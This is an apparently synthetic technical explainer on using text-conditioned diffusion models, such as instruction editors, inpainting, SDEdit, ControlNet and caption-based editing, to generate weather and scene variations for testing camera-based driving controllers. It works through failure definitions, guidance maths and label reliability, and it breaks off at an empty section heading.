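# Text-conditioned diffusion models for finding failures of camera-based controllers

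## Camera-based controllers and the search for their failures

A camera-based controller computes its actions mainly from camera images. Examples include software that keeps a car in its lane and a robot arm that reaches for objects in its camera's view. These controllers learn from recorded images and can fail when a scene looks unlike the recordings, for instance at dusk or in a dust storm. Engineers can look for such failures in advance with text-conditioned diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or video in steps, guided by a written description. Since 2023, researchers have used these models to redraw existing scenes with different weather, light and surroundings, and have then checked whether the controller still behaves correctly.

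Driving software comes in two designs. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 studies, calls them modular and end-to-end. In a modular system, a perception model extracts information from the image, such as the road area or the positions of other cars, and separate software uses it for planning and control. An end-to-end system converts sensor input directly into commands.

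The running example is an end-to-end lane-keeping network modelled on DAVE-2, which the chip company Nvidia released in 2016. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained one for a full-size Volkswagen Passat. Each camera frame measures 800 by 503 pixels, and cropping the top 204 rows and the bottom 35 leaves mostly road. Five convolutional layers, which respond to local visual patterns, and three fully connected layers then reduce the image to a single number, the steering command. The network learned from 292,000 pairs of images and steering commands, collected over 150 drives, by minimising the squared difference between its own command and the recorded one. The images had no labels for kerbs or other road features, so the network learned whatever cues it uses to find the road from how roads looked on those drives.

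### The problem in symbols

Let x be the state of the vehicle, consisting of its position, heading and speed, and let E be everything outside it, including buildings, weather and time of day. The camera maps x and E to an image, o = S(x, E), and the controller maps the image to an action, u = π(o). *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) uses nearly the same setup and adds a set of unsafe states that the system must never enter. In a modular system, π has two stages. In the notation of *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a perception module h produces an observation, and a controller g computes the action from it.

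Testing with generated images puts one more function into this chain. A generator G takes the camera image o, a text prompt p, a spatial condition c (for example a map of which pixels are road) and random noise z, and returns a redrawn image õ. At each time step t the system then runs as follows:

- the camera produces oₜ = S(xₜ, E)
- the generator redraws it as õₜ = G(oₜ, p, cₜ, zₜ)
- the controller acts on the redrawn image, uₜ = π(õₜ)
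- the vehicle moves, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

The prompt appears only in the second line. A prompt for snow whitens the roadside but doesn't change the function f, which describes the physics, so the tyres grip as before.

A requirement φ is a condition on the whole sequence of states x₀, x₁, …, x_T, which each run either satisfies or violates. For lane keeping, φ might be that the car always stays less than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) counts a car as having left its lane at that distance. The tester searches for a prompt, a spatial condition and a noise sample that produce a run that violates φ.

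### One bad frame and one bad run

"Failure" means different things in open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test feeds the controller fixed images, so its output doesn't affect the images it receives next. In a closed-loop test, each action changes the scene and therefore the next image.

For a single image the tester needs to know the right answer. Recorded footage often supplies one, in the form of the angle a human driver chose. Where no such label exists, testers borrow a trick from ordinary software testing called a metamorphic relation: a rule about how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. A program that computes sines can be checked against the rule sin(−i) = −sin(i), even if nobody knows the value of sin(i). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, applied the idea to steering. A change of weather leaves the road where it was, so the network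 should steer about the same, and a failure is any image for which

|π(õ) − π(o)| > ε

where ε is a tolerance, set in their experiments at 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees. The rule compares the network with itself. If the command on the original image was already wrong, a large change might even be an improvement. It also presumes that the redrawn picture still shows the same road, which a generator does not guarantee.

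A whole run fails when it violates φ. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses a typical definition, in which the car fails if it drives off a one-lane road or crosses into the opposite lane of a two-lane one. On the real Passat, Lambertenghi and colleagues also recorded collisions, steering too little or too much in a bend, and steering so erratic at the start that the run could not begin.

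A simple calculation shows how much the two definitions differ. Ul Haq and colleagues estimate that a car travelling at 30 km/h with a steady steering error of 2.5 degrees drifts about one metre off line in 2.7 seconds. If the camera records 20 frames per second, an error of that size on a single frame lasts 0.05 seconds and, by the same calculation, moves the car sideways by less than two centimetres. The next frame shows the road from the shifted position, and a network that has learned to recover will steer back. The car's path therefore depends on whether the errors cancel or add up. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) write in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that errors unrelated from one moment to the next produce a slight wobble around the correct path, while a lasting bias to one side ends in a crash.

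The timing of an error also matters. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar average error, one of which crashed on every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. On recorded data, its visible flaw was one large, brief error in a bend. Chakraborty and Bansal point out that location matters too, since a misjudgement that is harmless in an empty hallway can destroy a fast drone beside a wall. For a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera, they rendered the camera's view at every point of a grid of positions and headings, recorded the resulting command, and computed the set of starting states from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway. Many of the failures attributable to the vision network began near the runway's edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where little of the runway is in view. Their calculation holds for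 one environment E at a time, such as one runway in the morning, and E is what a text prompt varies.

Open-loop results can be poor predictors of closed-loop ones. In simulation, Codevilla and colleagues evaluated 45 driving networks at several stages of training and found an absolute correlation of 0.39 between squared steering error and the share of trips completed. It rose to 0.77 when the test images included views from cameras pointing to either side, because those show what a car sees once it has strayed. Ul Haq and colleagues ran three steering networks through 90 simulated scenarios each. Open-loop and closed-loop results disagreed in 45 to 63 percent of scenarios, depending on the network, almost always because the network looked acceptable on recorded images but drove unsafely in closed loop. Of the 194 cases that looked acceptable on recorded images, 150 ended with the car dangerously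 far from the lane centre. In one of these, the steering error stayed under one degree on every frame, but the car still left its lane.

In the same data, 74 of the 76 cases with a large open-loop error also failed on the road. This seems to suggest that testers can trust a bad open-loop score, if not a good one, though a cautious tester might not rely on that.

The three networks were trained on real footage and performed poorly in the simulator, failing in 224 of 270 runs overall, so most predictions of failure would have been correct. The score averages the error over a whole scenario, so a high value indicates sustained error rather than one bad frame.

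In tests on a real car, an image filter's effect on driving did not match the steering error it caused on recorded images. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied hand-written filters to the Passat's live camera feed. Simulated raindrops on the lens had changed the network's command on recorded images by as much as 3.78 radians, more than half a turn of the steering wheel, yet the car finished its route with the filter at full strength. With a high-pass filter, which had about an eighth of the raindrop filter's average squared error, the car collided after 96 percent of the route. These were individual runs on one street at 20 km/h, with little repetition, so the ranking of filters could change. The mismatch also appears in modular systems. *MoDitector* (2025) reports that random noise added to the output of single modules rarely caused system failures unless the noise was extreme.

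### Operational design domains and the limits of simulators

A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself, including road types, regions, speeds, weather and times of day. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) notes that safety standards such as ISO/PAS 21448 and UN Regulation 157 require extensive testing across the ODD. Road tests in every condition cost too much, so most closed-loop testing happens in simulators.

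Driving simulators run on game engines such as Unity and Unreal, and developers have to build each visual condition in them. The Udacity simulator, a common choice in this research, has different times of day plus rain, snow and fog. Adding autumn leaves or a Moroccan street requires new models, textures and lighting, and someone who knows the engine. Recorded data often cover even fewer conditions. Ul Haq and colleagues found only sunny weather in the real test footage that Udacity released.

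Even a short list of conditions produces more combinations than anyone can run. The simulator setup of Ul Haq and colleagues had 32 adjustable attributes and more than 2³² combinations, and each scenario took up to 20 or 30 minutes of computing. Faster image generation lengthens the list of conditions, so testers still have to choose which combinations to run.

### From one training set per condition to a prompt

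The first attempts to add weather without rebuilding a simulator altered recorded images. *DeepTest* (2017) used simple filters to add blur, fog and rain. Zhang and colleagues objected that its rain was just lines drawn over a dry scene, so a steering error might come from the crude image rather than a weakness in the network.

Their own tool, DeepRoad, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They took 1,000 frames from a YouTube video of driving in heavy snow and 1,000 from one of hard rain, and trained the GAN to translate between sunny footage and each of these. Because they had no matching images of the same scene in different weather, they used two encoders to map both kinds of image into one shared code. A further training term required a sunny image translated into snow and back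 to match the original, which helps keep the road in place.

DeepRoad then compared steering commands before and after translation. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, it found 5,279 inconsistent frames in rain for a network called Autumn and 656 for another called Rwightman. At 40 degrees, Rwightman's count fell to zero but Autumn's did not change, so Autumn seems to have broken down wholesale on the generated images. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn suffers from having no memory of earlier frames. But Autumn also uses optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, which a generator may disturb by redrawing each frame separately. Counting inconsistent frames in an open-loop test cannot show which explanation is correct.

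DeepRoad gave snow and rain one fixed look each. TACTIC, the tool that Li, Pan and colleagues (2021) present in *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions*, can vary that look. Its GAN splits an image into content, such as the shape of the road, and style, a list of numbers that captures light, cloud and the amount of rain. TACTIC keeps the content and searches over styles. At each step it changes the current style slightly, redraws the test images, and keeps the new style if it increases the sum of two measures, which are how far the steering commands move and how many new patterns of activity appear inside the driving network. In night scenes, this search produced about 18,700 steering errors above 10 degrees in 22,456 images, compared with about 3,000 for randomly chosen styles.

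Both tools depend on collected footage. Li and colleagues gathered a separate YouTube dataset and trained a separate model for each of five types of environment, and finding each harmful style then took about 15 hours. The styles are also hard to interpret, because each is a point in a high-dimensional space and an engineer can't tell from it whether the glare or the wet road caused the failure.

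With pretrained text-conditioned models, testers no longer have to collect training images. As Baresi and colleagues note, such a model needs only an input image and a description of the change. They described 52 conditions in words, including a dust storm and twelve named cities, and used some of them to edit a simulator's images while the controller drove. A condition that causes failures now has a readable name, although the name may not identify which detail of the image was responsible. Whoever trained the general model still had to collect images, and a tester has little say over which places and weather conditions that model draws well. Diffusion models also introduce new problems. They take seconds per image, consecutive frames can differ sharply, and the model may widen or bend the road it was supposed to preserve.

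### Diffusion models that generate traffic or sensor noise

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) has a similar name but addresses a different task. It studies a car that crosses an intersection while another vehicle approaches. The car receives four numbers at each step, the other vehicle's relative position and velocity, and a diffusion model generates a series of 23 measurement errors likely to end in a collision. Such series are rare. When the other vehicle came from the south, 707 million random simulations produced 1,028 collisions, so a model that generates such series directly is useful. The paper also describes SAFE-SIM, which uses a diffusion model to generate aggressive manoeuvres for another vehicle.

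SAFE-SIM changes how the surrounding traffic moves, and Wang and colleagues corrupt measurements that have already replaced the image. Neither generates a new image o. Their results show how a car responds to a vehicle that cuts in or to a bad distance estimate, but not how a lane-keeping network would steer on the same road in fog.

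## How text and layout steer a diffusion model

The three generators that Baresi and colleagues placed between a simulator's camera and a steering network all derive from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model from 2022. They take the same inputs as the generator G described above: a camera image o, a prompt p, in some cases a spatial condition c, and random noise z. A tester wants the image to determine the road and the prompt to change only the weather, and the generators differ in how well they achieve this.

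### From noise to an image

Diffusion models learn by repairing damaged images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, take a clean training image v₀ and mix it with random noise z at a randomly chosen level k between 1 and 1,000:

vₖ = √aₖ · v₀ + √(1 − aₖ) · z

Here k is the noise level, because t already denotes the car's time steps. As k rises, aₖ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. With the settings of Ho and colleagues, the image has a weight of 0.28 and the noise 0.96 at level 500. At level 1,000, the image's weight is below 0.01. A neural network e receives the mixture vₖ and its level k and predicts the noise z. Training reduces the squared error ‖z − e(vₖ, k)‖² over many images, levels and noise samples.

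Generation runs in the opposite direction. The computer draws pure noise as v₁₀₀₀ and moves down one level at a time:

vₖ₋₁ = (vₖ − bₖ · e(vₖ, k) / √(1 − aₖ)) / √(1 − bₖ) + σₖ · z′

Here bₖ, which lies between 0.0001 and 0.02, is the amount of noise added between level k − 1 and level k, and aₖ is the product (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)…(1 − bₖ). Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise, and every step except the last also adds fresh noise z′ of strength σₖ.

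The loop needs many steps because a single guess from pure noise would be blurry. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of all the images that could have produced the noisy input. After each small step, fewer images remain possible, so the next prediction is sharper. Later sampling methods skip most noise levels. Baresi and colleagues used 30 steps and saw no clear gain from more.

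Changing the random seed, which sets the starting noise, drastically changes the image even when the prompt stays the same (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022, *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*). A failure on one generated image is therefore evidence about one combination of prompt and seed, and a tester who wants to make a claim about fog in general has to try several seeds.

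Running this loop on full-size images takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that training the strongest earlier models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics processor. The paper's method, which became Stable Diffusion, first trains a pair of networks called an autoencoder. The encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent), and the decoder turns the grid back into an image. Stable Diffusion compresses 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so each cell stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels. All the noising and denoising then happens on the grid, with v₀ as the compressed image, and the decoder runs once at the end.

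Rombach and colleagues designed the compression to discard only detail that people barely notice, but a steering network may depend on some of that detail. A distant lane line one or two pixels wide fills a fraction of a cell, and if the decoder redraws it slightly thinner, the controller's input has changed before any edit takes place.

### How the prompt enters

A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network mix these vectors into the image. Every position in the image produces a query, every word produces a key and a value, and the layer computes

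softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores how well each word matches each position. The softmax converts a position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the words' values. Suppose the prompt is "snowy road" and a position on the verge has scaled scores of 2 for "snowy" and 0 for "road". The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, so this position takes most of its update from "snowy". When Hertz and colleagues plotted such weights as maps, the pixels that formed a bear attached mostly to the word "bear". But the formula doesn't confine "snowy" to the verge. Positions on the carriageway can score highly for it too.

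Cross-attention alone often follows the prompt too weakly. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the condition for a random share of examples, so one network learns to predict noise both with the prompt and with an empty prompt ∅. During generation the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler extrapolates from one through the other:

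ẽ = e(v, ∅) + s · [e(v, p) − e(v, ∅)]

The number s is the guidance scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the result is the ordinary prediction for that prompt, and above 1 the sampler overshoots that prediction. Ho and Salimans write the same formula with 1 + w in place of s, so s = 10 corresponds to w = 9.

The overshoot has a statistical interpretation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a noisy image v has the label p is proportional to P(v | p) / P(v). The sampler subtracts predicted noise, and subtracting the difference between the two predictions moves the image in the direction that raises this probability. Guidance therefore imitates sampling from a distribution proportional to P(v | p) · P(p | v)ʷ, which favours images that a classifier would label with high confidence. Ho and Salimans illustrate such a distribution with three overlapping clusters of points. As guidance grows,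 the clusters move apart and most of each cluster's mass shrinks into a small region. *Generative Models* (2026) likewise describes guidance as reducing diversity in exchange for closer agreement with the prompt.

This affects how to interpret a failure. With a guidance scale of 10, "fog" tends to produce unmistakable fog, and a controller that fails in it may still cope with ordinary thin haze. The classifier interpretation of guidance is also only approximate. As Ho and Salimans note, the difference between the trained network's two predictions need not match the gradient of any real classifier, so a guided image is not guaranteed to be probable.

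### Instruction editing with two scales

Stable Diffusion takes a description of the whole picture, while an instruction editor takes an existing picture and a command such as "change season to autumn". The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) names InstructPix2Pix as the first model trained to follow such commands.

Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) had no large collection of photographs from before and after an edit, so they generated the training data for their image editor, *InstructPix2Pix*. For each of 700 image captions, they wrote an editing command and an edited caption by hand, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. GPT-3 produced more than 454,000 further examples. For each pair of captions, Stable Diffusion generated 100 pairs of images with a technique that keeps the two images alike, and an automatic filter kept at most four pairs. Finally, they fine-tuned Stable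 Diffusion to turn the first image of a pair into the second, given the command. The editor therefore learned what to leave unchanged from synthetic pairs that match only roughly, and nothing in its training specifically taught it to preserve the road.

InstructPix2Pix has two inputs to obey, the image o and the command p, and each has its own scale:

ẽ = e(v, ∅, ∅) + s_I · [e(v, o, ∅) − e(v, ∅, ∅)] + s_T · [e(v, o, p) − e(v, o, ∅)]

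The formula follows from writing the probability of a result v, given both inputs, as proportional to P(v) · P(o | v) · P(p | o, v). Taking logarithms and then gradients turns this product into a sum of three terms, and the scales multiply the second and third. The command could also come before the image in the product, but Brooks and colleagues tried other splits and found that the image-first one worked better in practice. In training they blanked the image, the command, or both, each for 5 percent of examples, so that the network could make all three predictions.

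A single latent number shows how the scales interact. Take a cell at the edge of a road and the command "make it a desert". Suppose that a low clean value in this cell means asphalt and a high one means sand, although real latent numbers have no such plain meaning. The current noisy value is 0.50, with weights √a = 0.8 for the image and √(1 − a) = 0.6 for the noise. The network predicts noise of 0.20 with neither input, 0.50 with the image alone, and 0.45 with image and command. With an image scale of 2 and a text scale of 10, the settings of Baresi and colleagues, the combined prediction is

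0.20 + 2 × (0.50 − 0.20) + 10 × (0.45 − 0.50) = 0.30

and the estimated clean value is (0.50 − 0.6 × 0.30) / 0.8 = 0.40. The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Image scale | Text scale | Combined noise prediction | Estimated clean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The image alone, at scale 1, would give 0.25, the value for the original asphalt. Raising the text scale to 15 pushes the cell to 0.59, so sand spreads over the edge and the road gets narrower. Raising the image scale to 3 pushes it to 0.18, past the original asphalt, and the edit disappears. The command would change the prediction more in a cell far out on the verge, so sand would appear there at a lower text scale. But the same text scale multiplies the difference in every cell, so a value high enough to turn a green hillside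 into dunes may be too high for the road's edge.

Brooks and colleagues got their best results with text scales of 5 to 10 and image scales of 1 to 1.5, adjusting both for each picture. Baresi and colleagues needed one setting for thousands of frames and chose an image scale above 1.5. Even so, their automatic check of the road's shape rejected about 48 percent of the instruction-edited images.

The editor has other weaknesses that no choice of scale fixes. It can't change the viewpoint, and it struggles with counting and with positions such as "to the left of". It also sometimes fails to isolate the object named in the command, or changes far more than the command requires. For example, a tester who asks for one extra parked car on the right may find that the rest of the street has changed too.

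Testers in 2026 also use newer instruction editors such as Qwen-Image-Edit, which Alibaba released in 2025. It processes the input image with a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) for the content and with an autoencoder for the appearance. The tester still supplies an image and a command, but has to calibrate the scale settings again because those found for InstructPix2Pix don't carry over.

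### Repainting around a mask

Inpainting protects the road directly. The tester marks the pixels to keep, and the model regenerates the rest to fit the prompt. In one common form, after every denoising step, the sampler replaces the protected region of the latent with the same region of the original latent, noised to the current level. The network generates surroundings that fit the original road because that road is part of its input at every step.

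Baresi and colleagues took the mask from the simulator, which labels every road pixel exactly. Their check rejected fewer than 1 percent of the inpainted images, but a low rate was to be expected because the check compared the shape of the road, which the mask had already preserved. On real photographs, a segmentation network has to produce the mask, and its errors carry over into the test images. If it misses a strip of road, the generator can replace that strip with grass.

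The model can change everything outside the mask, including things that matter for driving. For a simulated city, Baresi and colleagues had to protect pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights as well. Hertz and colleagues object that a mask also discards useful structure, because the model ignores what the regenerated area contained. It may replace a row of houses with a forest, or with a side street that joins the protected road where the original had none.

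The protected pixels also keep their old appearance. After an edit to night, the road still shows afternoon light and the shadows of trees that are no longer in the image. Inpainting can therefore test whether a controller depends on the surroundings, but not whether it copes with a wet, sandy or dark road surface. The visible seam between old and new pixels could also cause steering errors, and those errors would come from the editing method.

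### Restarting from a partly noised image

The denoising loop can start from an existing picture instead of pure noise. Meng, He and colleagues (2021) built *SDEdit* to turn rough colour sketches into realistic photographs without retraining the model. The method adds a moderate amount of noise to the picture and runs only the remaining steps. With a text-conditioned model, a prompt steers those steps, but it has to describe the finished picture because the model has not learned to follow commands.

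Large shapes remain detectable under noise that hides small ones, because noise averages out over a large area. Halfway through the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the noise on each pixel has a weight of 0.96, against 0.28 for the image. Averaging over a patch of 16 by 16 pixels shrinks the noise by a factor of 16, to 0.06, while the image's contribution stays at 0.28. The network can still detect where a hillside meets the sky, but a thin lane line is lost in the noise, and the model draws a new one where it predicts a line is likely.

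The starting level, t₀, runs from 0 (the original picture) to 1 (pure noise). Meng and colleagues found that values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable sketches, and that higher values gave more realistic but less faithful results. They also prove a limit on how far the result can move. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖õ − o‖² ≤ σ² · (C·σ² + d + 2√(−d · log δ) − 2 log δ)

where σ is the noise level at t₀, C is a bound on the squared size of the network's output, and d here is the number of values in the image.

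This guarantee is too weak for a tester because it limits the total change to an image but not where the change occurs. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has d = 786,432, so even at a noise level of 0.1, the second term alone permits a squared distance of about 7,860. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, erasing a white line that covers 2,000 pixels of black asphalt produces a squared distance of only 6,000.

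Broad areas of brightness survive the noise best, so turning noon into midnight takes a high starting noise level, which also erases the lane markings. Brooks and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared SDEdit with InstructPix2Pix. SDEdit did reasonably well when only the style changed, but it had trouble preserving individual objects through larger edits. For edits of equal strength, InstructPix2Pix stayed closer to the input. Brooks and colleagues measured closeness with CLIP, a network that compares the overall content of pictures, so the result may not hold for the exact course of a road.

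Baresi and colleagues used a partial restart to repair the seams that inpainting leaves. They noised the inpainted image to 50 percent and denoised it again, which redraws the road and the surroundings together. Higher noise levels risked losing the road. They added a ControlNet to preserve the road's outline during this second pass.

### ControlNet with edge and segmentation maps

ControlNet lets a user guide a diffusion model with a drawing. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) designed it in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* to give Stable Diffusion this control without degrading its existing abilities. Datasets that pair photographs with maps of, say, object shapes hold around 100,000 examples, while Stable Diffusion was trained on a collection 50,000 times larger. Retraining the whole model on so little data could erase much of what it had learned.

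They therefore freeze the original network and train a copy of part of it. Let F be a block of layers with frozen weights Θ, and let h be the block's input. The copy starts with the same weights, now called Θ′, and also receives the spatial condition c. The combined block computes

y = F(h; Θ) + Z₂(F(h + Z₁(c); Θ′))

Z₁ and Z₂ are small connecting layers whose weights all start at zero. At the beginning of training both output zero, so y equals the original block's output and the model draws as well as before. They can still learn because the derivative of w · h with respect to w is h, even when w = 0, so the first training step moves w away from zero. When Zhang, Rao and Agrawala replaced the zero layers with ordinary random ones, performance fell to about that of a much smaller add-on. They conclude that the random start had destroyed the copied knowledge.

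In Stable Diffusion, the copy covers the 12 encoding blocks and the middle block of the denoising network, and its outputs feed into the frozen half that builds the picture. Each training step takes about a third longer than it would without the copy. For thousands of steps, the model produces good pictures that don't match the map, then abruptly starts to match it, in one run at step 6,133.

An edge map conditions the model on a line drawing, which an algorithm makes by marking where brightness changes sharply in the camera image. The drawing holds the outlines of the road, the kerbs and any lane markings with enough contrast, and leaves colour, texture and light to the prompt. It also includes lines that should change, such as the edges of a tree's shadow. These look like any other edge, so the model may turn them into cracks or painted lines. A faded lane marking may fall below the algorithm's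 threshold, which leaves the model with no guide for drawing it. Baresi and colleagues found that a stronger edge condition preserved the road better but reduced the variety and realism of the images. With edge guidance, a text scale of 10 and 50 percent noise, their check rejected 12 percent of the refined images.

A segmentation map labels every pixel with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Unlike an edge map, it shows which side of an outline is road. But if the whole road surface has a single label, the map doesn't specify the lanes, so the model can generate one lane or three, with solid or broken lines, and still match it. This is a serious problem for testing a network that steers by lane markings, so a tester would want a separate class for markings or an additional edge map. Combining a segmentation map with an edge map is simple, because the outputs of several ControlNets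 can be added together.

Models also follow these maps imperfectly. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala used ControlNet to generate images from the segmentation maps of ADE20K, a dataset of varied everyday scenes, and ran a segmentation network on the results. The average overlap between the recovered and original regions, measured as shared area divided by combined area, was 0.35, compared with 0.58 for the same network on the real photographs. Some of the drop may come from the segmentation network, which makes more mistakes on unfamiliar images. ADE20K also contains many small objects, which are probably harder to reproduce than a wide road in the foreground. Still, the map strongly influences ControlNet's image but doesn't fully determine it, so a tester can't use the map as the correct answer without checking the image.

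A tester who changes the text guidance scale may also change how closely the model follows the road. If the model receives the map for both the prediction with the prompt and the one without it, the subtraction in the guidance formula largely cancels the map's effect, and a higher scale amplifies only the text. If it receives the map only for the prediction with the prompt, a higher scale amplifies the map too, often far too strongly. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala chose the second arrangement and weighted each connection according to its resolution.

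### Conditioning on 3D boxes and road maps

An edge map or segmentation map describes a scene from one camera's viewpoint. Many cars have several cameras, and their images have to show the other vehicles in consistent positions. *MagicDrive* (2023) generates images for such a set of cameras from a 3D description of the scene instead of an existing photograph. It builds on the same kind of latent diffusion model as Stable Diffusion.

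The description has three levels. Text and the position and direction of each camera set the overall scene, three-dimensional boxes mark the vehicles and other objects in the foreground, and a road map supplies the background. *MagicDrive* shows that flattening everything into one map seen from above doesn't guide the picture precisely enough. For example, a flat map has no heights, so a van and a low sports car with the same footprint look identical on it. The generator therefore handles the levels separately, some through cross-attention, as with text, and some through an added encoder branch whose output joins the main network, much as in ControlNet. A further attention layer connects the views of different cameras, so a lorry that leaves one image can enter the next with the same colour.

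This kind of conditioning sets the position, size and direction of each object and the course of the road. A tester can move a box two metres to the left and generate a scene that nobody has recorded, which none of the editing methods above can do reliably. The conditioning does not determine the buildings, the weather, the road surface or the appearance of the vehicles, nor does it determine anything the annotators left out, such as a traffic cone or a pothole.

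The boxes also serve as labels. A perception model should report a pedestrian wherever a box is labelled "pedestrian". These labels are wrong when the generator doesn't draw what the boxes prescribe. A distant pedestrian 16 pixels tall covers two rows of cells in a latent grid like Stable Diffusion's, and the generator can easily omit the pedestrian. A detector that reports nobody is then correct, but the test counts a miss. With editing methods, a tester can compare the result with the original photograph. When an image is generated from a layout, the tester has only the boxes and the finished picture, and has to check by some other means whether the two agree.

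### Editing a real photograph through its caption

Changing one word of a prompt usually changes the entire picture, even with the same starting noise. Hertz and colleagues prevent this with a method they call prompt-to-prompt editing. It relies on their observation that the cross-attention weights, which determine how strongly each word acts on each position, largely fix the layout and do so early in denoising.

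The method runs two generations in parallel from the same noise, one with the original prompt and one with the edited prompt. At each step, it copies the attention weights from the first run into the second but keeps the values that belong to the new words. If the edit changes "bicycle" to "car", the car appears where the bicycle was. For an added phrase such as "in the snow", the method copies weights only for the words that both prompts share. It can also multiply the weights of one word by a number between −2 and 2, which lets a tester adjust the amount of snow.

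Copying the weights for only part of the run lets the new content take its own shape. Hertz and colleagues got a bicycle instead of the intended car when they copied the weights at every step, and lost almost all of the original scene when they copied none.

All this works on pictures that the model has generated itself, because their starting noise is known. For a camera image, the tester first has to find noise from which the model would reproduce that image, a search called inversion. Adding random noise isn't enough. As *MDP* (2023) explains, the process is random, and denoising won't necessarily lead back to the same photograph. The usual method relies on DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise and is therefore deterministic, and runs it backwards:

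vₖ₊₁ = √aₖ₊₁ · v̂₀ + √(1 − aₖ₊₁) · e(vₖ, k, p)

Here v̂₀ = (vₖ − √(1 − aₖ) · e(vₖ, k, p)) / √aₖ is the current estimate of the clean image. Each backward step uses the noise prediction at level k, but the forward run later uses the prediction at level k + 1. The two differ slightly, and the errors build up over the run. A high guidance scale makes these errors worse. Hertz and colleagues report that lowering the scale improves the reconstruction but limits how much the edit can change.

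Null-text inversion removes much of this drift. *Noise Map Guidance* (2024) describes the idea: the path of the backward run serves as a reference, and the method adjusts the vector for the empty prompt until the guided forward run follows that path. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, use it to test image classifiers on edited photographs. At each level k they solve

min over ∅ₖ of ‖vₖ₋₁ − S(v̂ₖ, ∅ₖ, p)‖²

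where vₖ₋₁ is the reference value, v̂ₖ is the current value of the forward run, and S is one guided DDIM step. The weights of the model stay fixed, and only the empty prompt's vector changes from level to level.

This optimisation takes time for every photograph. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) avoids it by replacing the empty prompt with the original photograph's caption. During reconstruction, the difference in the guidance formula is then e(v, p) − e(v, p) = 0, so a high scale has no effect. With an edited caption p*, the formula becomes e(v, p) + s · [e(v, p*) − e(v, p)], so guidance amplifies the difference between the predictions for the two captions. The method is approximate because it relies on the forward run having stayed close to the reference so far.

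Even a good inversion can visibly distort the photograph, and a steering network might react to the distortion instead of the edit. A tester can separate the two effects by reconstructing the photograph without the edit and comparing the network's output on the reconstruction with its output on the original.

The attention weights are also coarse. In Imagen, the Google model that Hertz and colleagues used, the weights they copied form maps with at most 32 cells per side. On the Passat's 800-pixel-wide camera frames, each cell would span 25 pixels. Such maps are precise enough to keep a road in the same part of the picture, but not to keep a lane line in place.

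Prabhu and colleagues found the results highly sensitive to the share of steps that reuse the original image's self-attention maps, which link positions in the picture to one another. No single value suited every edit, so their program tries a range of values and uses CLIP to judge whether the change in the image matches the change in the caption. Large changes, such as a new background or new weather, needed a small share, so the method preserves the scene's layout least in the edits that interest driving testers most.

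## Testing perception models on generated single images

An open-loop test compares the network's output on each image with a correct answer. Labelling thousands of generated images by hand would cancel out the savings from generating them. Testers instead take the answer from the photograph that the generator edited, the segmentation map that guided the generation, or a written requirement that the image had to satisfy.

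This is a stronger check than DeepRoad's, which compared a steering network only with its own earlier output. But the inherited answer may no longer fit, for example because the generator has left out a pedestrian. Let y be the inherited answer, y* the answer that a careful person would give for the generated image, and λ the share of images on which the two differ. Whenever the output h(õ) differs from y, either the network is wrong about the image or the label is. Therefore

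P(h(õ) ≠ y) ≤ P(h(õ) ≠ y*) + λ

If a test measures an error rate of 30 percent and 5 percent of the labels are wrong, the network's real error rate on those images is at least 25 percent.

### Changing one aspect of a caption

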